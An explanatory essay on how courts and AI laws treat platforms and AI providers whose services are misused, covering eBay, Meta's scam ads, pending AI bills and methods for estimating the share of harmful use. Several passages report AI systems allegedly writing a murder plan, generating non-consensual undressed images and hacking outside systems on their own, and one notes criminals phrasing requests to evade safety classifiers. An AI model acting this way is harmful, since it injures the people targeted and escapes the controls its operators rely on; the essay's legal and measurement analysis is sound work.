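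The trial judge called the surveys "methodologically flawed and of questionable value". He thought they were limited evidence of the total percentage of fakes at any given time, so "three in four" is Tiffany's estimate, not a judicial finding. But he accepted that a "significant portion" of the Tiffany silver listed on eBay during the surveys was counterfeit, and that people also sold a substantial number of genuine pieces there.

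eBay had about 100 million listings at any time, so fake Tiffany jewellery was presumably a tiny share of the site. Measuring across the whole site would have hidden the problem, while measuring only Tiffany silver made eBay look like a market for counterfeits. The judges did not have to choose between these measures, because they did not think a share could decide the case. Liability under trademark law depends on what the supplier knew or had reason to know. Tiffany argued that its surveys and letters, thousands of notices and many buyers' complaints had alerted eBay to a substantial problem. The Second Circuit held that this general awareness of fakes was not enough, and that to be liable a service must have some knowledge of which particular listings are infringing or will infringe.

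Tiffany suggested that eBay presume anyone offering five or more Tiffany pieces was selling counterfeits, but the judges found no factual basis for this. Quantity identifies an offender only if somebody knows how much an honest customer would buy or sell. There is no innocent explanation for a doctor buying 5,000 morphine tablets a month, but a dealer in second-hand silver may well have six Tiffany bracelets.

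The court also said that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not deliberately avoid learning the details. Such wilful blindness counts as knowledge. eBay escaped liability on this ground because it had done a good deal to find fakes. It spent as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety, removed listings within 24 hours of a report from Tiffany and suspended repeat offenders. These controls were evidence about its state of mind, although the court did not hold that every marketplace must spend as much.

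eBay did worse on a separate claim of false advertising. It had promoted Tiffany jewellery at low prices, and the appeals court told the trial judge to look again at whether this misled buyers. An advertisement may not imply that all the goods on a site are genuine when "a sizeable proportion" are fake. The share matters here, and it is no answer that eBay did not know which listings were false. Someone deciding whether to buy a necklace wants to know the chance that it is real.

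### Meta's 10% and $16 billion

Governments suing Meta over scam advertisements rely on both share and volume. Their figures come from internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025. According to The Next Web's *Meta projected $16 billion in scam ad revenue* (2026), Meta projected that these advertisements would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

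The 10% includes illegal gambling and banned products as well as scams, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, cites a narrower figure of $7 billion a year from advertisements that "present higher legal risk". If $16 billion was 10% of revenue, $7 billion was a little over 4%.

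Meta called the projection "a rough and overly-inclusive estimate" and said the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud. It says it removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and caught 92% of them before any user complained. The Next Web finds these claims hard to reconcile with 15 billion a day, but the 159 million counts advertisements and the 15 billion counts the times they were shown. Meta can show one advertisement millions of times before removing it. The 92% also doesn't measure how many scams Meta missed, because the total can't include undetected scams.

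Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other suspected fraudsters higher prices to deter them. Suppose the systems rate 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be frauds. If the ratings are accurate, 900 are frauds and 100 are honest, and Meta keeps running advertisements for all of them. Banning them all would stop the 900 frauds but also cut off the 100 honest businesses. A company could reasonably worry about those businesses, but Meta also earned money from the frauds. One of its internal assessments reportedly concluded that revenue from risky advertisements would almost certainly exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement.

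For an aiding-and-abetting claim, the 95% rule could be worse for Meta than the 10% or $16 billion figures. The plaintiffs against Twitter and the gun makers could point to large totals but not to any offender the company had singled out, and eBay acted on the listings it knew about. Meta, by contrast, assigned a level of suspicion to individual advertisers and treated some of them differently as a result. This still doesn't prove that it wanted the scams to succeed. Direct Sales gave discounts so that its customers would buy more, whereas Meta's higher prices should lead fraudsters to buy less. The US Virgin Islands, however, alleges that Meta "charged fraudsters extra for the right to advertise scams".

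A plaintiff might also do better by focusing on a few named advertisers than on the whole $16 billion. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on Meta's platforms over their lifetimes, equal to about 0.3% of the $16 billion. If Meta had strong reason to suspect those 63 and kept selling them ads, a case about them would resemble *Direct Sales* much more than a complaint about 15 billion ads a day would.

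### What the suits against Meta claim

The governments suing Meta mostly avoid having to prove that it joined in the frauds. The Virgin Islands filed a consumer-protection case in its own Superior Court in December 2025. Santa Clara County in California sued on 11 May 2026, alleging that Meta "knowingly facilitates and profits from billions of scam advertisements". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026) reports that the county wants a court order against Meta, civil penalties and repayment of people's losses, all of which California's consumer-protection laws allow.

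On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam advertisements, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. It alleges that Meta told the public it had strong tools against scams while ignoring findings of fraud and declining to use some of those tools. As with eBay's Tiffany advertisements, a high share of fraud would help show that Meta's assurances were misleading, even if Meta did not know which advertisements were false. The volume could determine the penalty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that the state wants a civil penalty for each violation, as well as Meta's profits from the advertisements. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether Meta is liable in any of the three cases.

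Private plaintiffs have mostly lost. One obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Two Florida financial advisers sued Meta because fraudsters had used their names and faces to promote a stock. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed their first complaint under Section 230 in March (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). They then dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats. In August the judge called Meta's arguments for ending the case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

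Federal securities law is another obstacle, because it can bar class actions that investors bring under state law. It ended the *Bouck* suit, and Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that two more suits, over nearly $30 million in investors' losses, failed on the same ground in July.

Before *Bouck* ended, Seeborg ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta there, because Meta's own AI tools had generated the images and text in the fraudulent advertisements. That ruling matters more to AI providers than most of the cases Meta has won, because their models also generate content. When a fraudster asks B for a phishing letter, B's model writes it, so B may have a weaker claim to Section 230 than a platform that only displays what its users upload. If other judges follow Seeborg, a provider could lose that protection for a single phishing letter, even if its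 model also wrote millions of honest letters.

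## What AI laws, bills and lawsuits count today

The main American AI laws and bills set no percentage of harmful use above which a provider becomes liable. Some apply based on a tool's main purpose, others based on the number of deaths or the amount of money lost, and some of the newest proposals could punish a company over a single crime. Judge Seeborg's ruling on Meta's AI tools raises the prior question of whether a provider makes the harmful material or only passes it on.

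### Maker or intermediary

A company that passes on other people's material is usually liable only if it knew about a particular wrong or took part in it, which is why Twitter and eBay won. A manufacturer can be held liable more easily. If a lemonade bottle explodes in somebody's hand because of a flaw in the glass, the bottler must pay even if the other ten million bottles were sound. So if courts treat Provider B, the general assistant, as the manufacturer of its answers, a victim might win without showing that harmful use was common by any measure.

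Section 230's protection depends on who created the material. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. By that test, B seems to have created at least part of any phishing letter its model writes. B could answer that the fraudster asked for the letter, and that a model only recombines what other people wrote, much as a search engine displays extracts from their pages. At the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch assumed that an AI that writes poems or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and so loses the protection. The Supreme Court decided the case without settling that question.

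In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The best-known chatbot ruling is weaker support for this than it may seem, because the defendant, Character.AI, had not relied on Section 230. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her suit against the company, whose chatbot had talked with her 14-year-old son before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The case later settled.

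A maker isn't liable for everything its product does. American product law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from the intended design, as with the lemonade bottle, from a design defect, where a reasonable change could have made every item safer. A claim over a chatbot that helped a murderer is more likely to be about design, and many courts decide such claims by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. B could then point to its 10 billion requests a month, because a model that refused more questions would also refuse more honest people. The share of harmful use may therefore affect whether the design was defective, even though a victim needs only one harm to sue.

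Some proposals would establish in law that AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Its findings, reproduced by Congress.wiki, describe a framework for product liability "without implicating expressive speech", presumably to counter the argument that free-speech law protects a chatbot's answers. The bill would make developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that is a proximate, or sufficiently direct, cause of harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). That provision is closer to a controls standard than to the strict-liability rule for exploding bottles.

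The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, offers state legislatures a model bill with a similar aim. It argues in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) that AI companies are taking advantage of courts' uncertainty about whether models are products. It bases its case for holding developers liable on their "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data and test results. That describes B well but D less well, because anyone who downloads D's open-weight model can change it.

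Without new legislation, plaintiffs will probably have to prove that an AI company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

### What the lawsuits rely on

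Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) blames the company's carelessness and false assurances for shootings, suicides and addiction among minors. The suit makes claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). None of these claims requires Florida to prove what share of ChatGPT's use is harmful.

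One shooting or suicide might be enough for the negligence or strict liability claims, if a court found that OpenAI was careless or its product defective and that this caused the death. The deception claims depend on whether OpenAI's assurances were true. To support them, the complaint cites a study in which chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors on around 45% of questions about world events. This is a share of faulty answers, not of harmful uses, and it covers several companies' products. It serves the same purpose as the share of counterfeits in the false-advertising claim against eBay.

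Public nuisance, by contrast, depends partly on total harm. It is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public holds in common, such as safety in the streets, so an injury to one household would not normally qualify. The number of violations also affects the penalty. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that the state threatens penalties in the billions. Each billion would require at least 100,000 violations. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands of children under 13, so the sum will depend heavily on whether a court counts advertisements, users or conversations.

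After Grok produced a large number of images that digitally undressed people around New Year 2026, a woman whose photograph it had altered filed *Doe v. xAI*, a proposed class action, in a federal court in California. She alleges, among other things, that Grok's design was defective. One picture is enough for her own claim, but to represent other people she must show that the class is so numerous that joining everyone in one ordinary suit would be impracticable. Forty members are often enough, so whether Grok made one million or three million such images hardly matters at that stage, though it would greatly affect the damages.

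Another suit relies on a single alleged crime. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. The plaintiff claims that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. Because that claim is about design and priorities, it does not require evidence of other murder plots.

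A single incident can also be evidence of fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the data behind the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a written murder plan, if the conversation was as the suit alleges, because no honest user needs one. This reasoning is harder to apply when each question looks ordinary. Florida prosecutors say the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busy. A hunter could ask about guns and ammunition, and a student handing out leaflets could ask when the campus would be busy.

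### Whether one crime is enough

The Florida State shooting killed two people and wounded six. After prosecutors read the suspect's chat logs, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, separate from the civil suit. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to Alachua Chronicle's *Attorney General James Uthmeier launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. His office later added to the investigation the case of a man accused of killing two doctoral students at another Florida university.

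In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law to make such prosecutions easier. If a chatbot or other AI product "participates in a crime", the companies that own, control or distribute it would be liable, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. A court could fine the company, order it to compensate victims, appoint a monitor or suspend its business in Florida. He plans to seek legislation in the session that begins in March, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*.

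On that wording, one crime is enough. But The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not release the full text or specify what a company must know or intend, which matters more than the number of crimes. Uthmeier has also spoken of products that "aid or abet" crime. In ordinary criminal law, aiding or abetting requires wanting the crime to succeed, and B's managers do not want that. If the bill keeps this requirement, it will rarely apply to B. If it requires only that the chatbot's answers helped, B could commit tens of thousands of offences a month while trying to prevent them, and a court could suspend its business over any one of them.

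*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) explains that only individuals can commit crimes under German law, so prosecutors would have to charge the person legally responsible for the company. That person could be guilty of assisting a user who generates images of child sexual abuse, but only if they had at least conditional intent, which roughly means they foresaw the crime and accepted that it might happen. The model's intended purpose and the quality of its content moderation can affect the outcome, but the number of images does not determine whether the person is an accomplice.

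Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a U.S. Senate bill on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The bill would make the agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). The bill came after AI companies disclosed that their own models had hacked outside systems, so it concerns agents that go wrong by themselves as well as users who misuse them.

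Hawley's examples of serious harm were an agent crashing a hospital emergency room and an agent shutting down a bank. Each is a single event, and he mentioned no minimum number of incidents. Earlier incidents could still help prove recklessness, as they did against the dog owner in *Knoller*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned at the Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

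A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (first reported by Wu, 2026, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters especially in misuse cases, because the victim of a forged letter or a fake nude has usually never been the provider's customer.

The GUARD Act, another of Hawley's bills, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). One conversation could apparently be enough for a penalty. But the bill mainly protects a chatbot's user from the chatbot, so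 it would do little for someone a fraudster targets with B's help.

### Tools made mainly for harm

Whether laws against deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people) cover a tool often depends on the tool's main purpose. This is the closest AI law comes to a share standard.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, allows suits against anyone who supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 and still a bill, would apply to products "primarily designed" to make unauthorised digital replicas of particular people. It would also cover products that have little other commercial use or are marketed for making such replicas.

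California's law on deepfake pornography, which the state strengthened from January 2026, applies a similar test to undressing tools. It defines a "deepfake pornography service" as one whose "primary purpose" is creating sexually explicit fakes. Victims can sue the people behind the service and, in some circumstances, a company that keeps supplying it with services after receiving notice of what it does. Like the ELVIS Act, this law creates liability for harm rather than just a duty to write plans or reports.

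Provider A's undressing app would fail any of these "primary purpose" tests if its pictures are of the kind the law covers, because 80% of its requests are harmful. It might pass the stricter "tailored to infringement" test in *Cox* because the other 20% are harmless. A court may also look at different evidence depending on whether a law says "purpose", "function" or "designed". Suppose a company builds a photo tool for clothes shops, but most of its users use it to undress their classmates in pictures. The company did not design the tool for that and may never have had that purpose, but a court could find that it has become the tool's primary function.

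A court must also decide what counts as the tool. If A's owner moves the undressing feature into a popular photo editor whose primary purpose is innocent, the owner's liability could depend on whether the court treats the feature as a separate service with its own primary purpose. Grok raises the same difficulty, because a law that covers only dedicated undressing apps would leave out a general chatbot that makes far more of the same pictures.

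The federal Take It Down Act avoids this difficulty by applying to each image individually. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires covered platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid report. A share-like test still helps determine which platforms must remove images, because the Act covers services that "primarily" provide a forum for users' content. An undressing app that sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it probably isn't a forum, but the Act also covers services that make non-consensual intimate images available in the regular course of business.

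### Counting deaths and dollars

Other rules set a threshold for how severe the damage must be, regardless of how much harmless use an AI model has. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use such a threshold to define the disasters that developers must plan for. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would use a similar one to protect developers from lawsuits, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute would use one to make them strictly liable.

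| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | safety plans and reports | in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | close to California's, after amendments | safety plans and reports | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, $1 billion in property damage, or use to develop weapons of mass destruction | conditional protection from lawsuits | proposed; under debate in April 2026 |
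| ARCH Act, model bill | at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of infrastructure | strict liability | model text, July 2026 |

SB 53 applies to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. The statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to harm on the scale in the table. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not give victims a right to sue over the disaster, so a developer that wrote an adequate plan, followed it and reported on time could owe nothing under SB 53 after 1,000 deaths. The families could still sue for negligence.

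Much ordinary misuse falls outside SB 53, whatever its volume. The deaths or losses must come from one incident, and the model must have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used Provider C's coding service to plan and run a billion-dollar theft, the cyberattack category would probably not apply, because humans were in charge.

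New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation, are also penalties for breaking these duties, not compensation for victims.

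A severity threshold needs a rule about causation, because criminals can often get the same information elsewhere. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a proposed federal law from Rep. Trahan's office, excludes the risk from information a model provides if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Repeating a paragraph from a chemistry textbook would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model gathers a hundred public facts and puts them in the right order, which may be the help a poisoner needs.

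OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, SB 3444. A developer would have to show that it did not act intentionally or recklessly and that it published safety and transparency reports to gain the bill's protection, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Oddly, a developer that was careless but not reckless could then be liable for one death under ordinary negligence law but protected from liability for a hundred deaths.

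The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, does the reverse. Ordinary law applies below its threshold, but above it the developer must pay "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The deaths and injuries that count toward the threshold can come from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any twelve months. The second option makes the bill a volume standard, because it counts the people harmed. If B's model caused two deaths a week, B would pass the threshold of 100 within a year, even if the model also answered billions of harmless requests.

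Adding up a year's losses gives a very different result from California's single-incident rule. Suppose B's 100,000 harmful requests a month cause an average of $1,000 in damage each. The yearly total of $1.2 billion exceeds the model bill's threshold, but no single incident comes close to $1 billion. The result would depend largely on whether money lost to fraud counts as "damage to property". The bill leaves this unclear, and a legislature adopting it should specify the answer.

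The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends strict liability partly because victims cannot see the safety decisions made inside AI laboratories. But under the cumulative threshold, a family that lost someone in an isolated incident would have to show that the same developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths within twelve months, which the developer might know but the family almost certainly would not. The family could still sue for negligence or a defective product, because the bill preserves those claims.

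The ARCH Act covers only general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The draft puts its suggested threshold, 10²⁶ operations, in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The bill excludes models designed and deployed for one narrow task, so it presumably wouldn't cover A's undressing app, however many victims the app had. It also exempts users and companies that merely build on someone else's model, although other laws still apply to them.

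Open-weight models get a special rule. If D's model were powerful enough, D would be strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of it, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. The general rule for B has neither the foreseeability limit nor the five-year cutoff. But B can change its filters or close an account at any time, while D would remain liable for copies it cannot find, including copies whose safeguards strangers had removed.

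## Measuring the share of harmful use

Lawyers will argue about the percentage of harmful use even if American AI laws set no threshold. A victim suing under a "primary purpose" law may need to show what people mainly use an app for, and a company defending the design of a general assistant will want to show how rarely people misuse it. Both need a figure that can withstand cross-examination, as the record companies' sampling study of LimeWire did.

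Nobody can read 10 billion requests a month, so researchers have to estimate the harmful share from a sample. They decide what to count, draw items at random, label each one harmful or harmless, correct for labelling mistakes and report a range. The result is called a prevalence estimate, after the medical term for the share of a population that has a disease.

### Choosing what to count

Suppose Provider C, the specialist coding service, has 10,000 accounts. Fifty belong to criminals who each make 400 harmful requests a month, and these are all of C's 20,000 harmful requests. Honest customers pay $20 a month, while the criminals pay $1,000 for a faster plan.

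| Unit | Harmful | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Accounts with a harmful request | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Revenue from those accounts | $50,000 | $249,000 | 20% |

C's lawyers would quote the 0.5% and a prosecutor would quote the 20%, and both figures would be correct. The share of revenue is relevant if the dispute is about whether C had a motive to tolerate criminals, but the share of requests better reflects what people use the service for. If the same 20,000 requests came from 2,000 customers who made ten each, the share of accounts would rise to 20% while the share of requests would stay at 2%.

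The share of accounts also depends on the period measured. If someone misuses C once in March, their account counts as harmful for the month but for only one of its weeks, so a monthly share will usually be higher than a weekly one. A request that the model refused contributed to no harm, so it isn't a harmful use, though a researcher may want to count such attempts separately.

The researcher also has to decide which uses to count in the total. Adding harmless traffic lowers the share of misuse, as it would if A's owner moved the undressing feature into a photo editor. Published usage figures also often leave out part of a business. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans and excludes the company's enterprise and education products and its coding product, Codex. The share of misuse on consumer plans might be very different from the share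 among programmers.

Social networks usually count views. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample than a post seen once, because content does harm by being seen. An AI provider has trouble doing the same. If one fraudster sends a chatbot's letter to a single pensioner and another sends one to a million, the provider sees two requests and usually does not know how many people received the letters.

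### How many uses someone has to read

For a simple random sample, a researcher can work out the number of uses to label with this formula:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

Here n is the sample size, p is the true share and r is the acceptable error as a fraction of p. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if many researchers repeated the study, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true share. The researcher has to guess p in advance, perhaps from a small pilot study.

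If the true share is 0.01% and the researcher wants an estimate within 20% of it, the range should run from 0.008% to 0.012%. The formula gives a sample of 3.84 × 0.9999 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.04), or about 960,000 uses. At a minute each, one person working full time would need about eight years to label them. The sample would contain only about 96 harmful uses, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number. If harm is rarer, the researcher needs a larger sample to find the same 96 or so cases.

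| Service | True share of requests | Requests to label for a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| A, undressing-image app | 80% | 24 |
| C, specialist coding service | 2% | about 4,700 |
| A service between C and B | 0.01% | about 960,000 |
| B, general assistant | 0.001% | about 9.6 million |

The formula is unreliable for a sample as small as A's, so a careful researcher would label a few hundred requests. That would still be enough to show that A's share is far above a threshold like Texas's one-third. A share standard with a high threshold therefore takes little labeling to apply. A threshold near B's share would require a very large study, and the estimated range might still include the threshold.

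A sample large enough to measure common uses of AI can be too small to measure the share of harmful use. OpenAI drew its figures on how people use ChatGPT from 100,000 de-identified conversations, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). That is plenty to estimate how much use is work-related. But if 0.01% of conversations were harmful, the sample would contain about ten of them, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.005% to 0.018%. If the share were 0.001%, there would be a 37% chance of finding none. A researcher who found none could conclude only that the share was probably below 0.003%.

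### Sampling more heavily where a classifier sees risk

Researchers can estimate the share of harmful use with less work if they sample the items most likely to be harmful more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest does this every day. Its safety software gives each item a risk score, and an item's chance of entering the sample rises with its score and its number of views. Pinterest then weights each item to correct for its chance of selection, so an item with 50 times the usual chance counts one-fiftieth as much. Over a year, this method raised the proportion of violating items in the samples by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone.

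Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 (0.01%) are harmful. A classifier, software that here sorts requests by risk, puts 100,000 requests in a high-risk group that includes 900 of the harmful ones. The other 100 are among the 9.9 million requests in the low-risk group. A researcher labels 50,000 requests from each group. This sample covers half of the high-risk group, so the researcher finds about 450 harmful requests there and doubles that number to estimate a total of about 900. The low-risk sample covers only one request in 198, so each harmful request found there counts as 198 in the estimate.

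These 100,000 labels give a margin of error of about 28%, which a simple random sample would need about 480,000 labels to match. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group. There is a 60% chance that the researcher finds nothing harmful there and estimates the share at about 0.009%. If the researcher finds one harmful request, the estimate rises to 0.011%. Dobi and colleagues report the same problem at Pinterest, where a few heavily weighted items can change a whole day's estimate.

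The saving disappears if criminals learn to write requests that the classifier scores as safe. If 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests were in the low-risk group, the researcher would find only four or five, and the margin of error would exceed 80%. Readers could at least see from the wide margin that the estimate was unreliable. If a company sampled only its high-risk group, its figure would be precise but leave out most of the harm. Pinterest avoids this by giving every item some chance of selection, however low its score.

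### Correcting for false alarms and misses

AI models now do much of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues found that using a model cut Pinterest's cost per thousand labels by about 95%. But models make mistakes, as people do, and when harm is rare, even a small error rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

A labeller's sensitivity is the proportion of harmful uses that it flags. Its specificity is the proportion of harmless uses that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a labeller has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and 0.01% of uses are harmful. These are the results for a million uses, rounded slightly:

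| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The labeller classifies 99.9% of uses correctly, but it flags 0.109% of uses as harmful, and only about 8% of those flags are right. A lawyer who presented the flagged share as the harmful share would overstate harmful use by a factor of eleven. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

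Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical tests in 1978, and researchers now apply it to AI labellers, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the labeller would produce if every use were harmless. Dividing by the denominator scales up the result to account for the harmful uses the labeller missed. In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00009 ÷ 0.899, which gives the true share of 0.01%.

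The correction works only if the researcher knows the specificity almost exactly. Suppose the researcher assumes it is 99.9% but the true figure is 99.89%. The labeller then produces 100 more false alarms per million than expected, the formula counts them as harmful uses, and the corrected share roughly doubles to 0.021%. If the true figure is 99.91%, the corrected share comes out slightly below zero.

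Estimating the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would require trusted human labels for about 380,000 harmless uses. Even then, the corrected share could be anywhere from about zero to twice the true share. Having people label the original sample would be a better use of the money.

Published studies have had this problem at much higher shares. In a survey discussed by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, so the range around the corrected estimate runs from below zero to nearly 10%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films, estimated specificity for one catalogue from only three examples.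 Three of the four corrected shares for that catalogue were negative.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite error, an undercount. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in an automated service agent's conversations. With a labeller that weak, a reported fault rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, and a reported rate near zero is almost no guide to the true one.

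A researcher can avoid the specificity problem by having people read every flagged use. In the example, they would read 1,090 uses and find the 90 harmful ones, and dividing 90 by the 90% sensitivity would give an estimate of 100 harmful uses in total. But the researcher still has to measure the sensitivity, which means finding harmful uses that the labeller missed, and there are only 10 of those among nearly a million unflagged uses.

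Anthropic did a similar check on contractors' conversations with its models from a period when its bioweapon filters were off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors wrote, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate research or weapon development. Counting all 1,197 transcripts as harmful would have greatly overstated harmful use. The check could not show how many dangerous transcripts the model had missed.

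### The shares that AI companies have published

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in distress are among the most detailed that an AI company has published about rare conversations. They show what an estimate of the share of misuse could look like, though they do not measure misuse, because someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is not harming anyone else.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
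|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages, presumably because most of what these users write is about other things. The two suicide figures are harder to compare because the user figure includes only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

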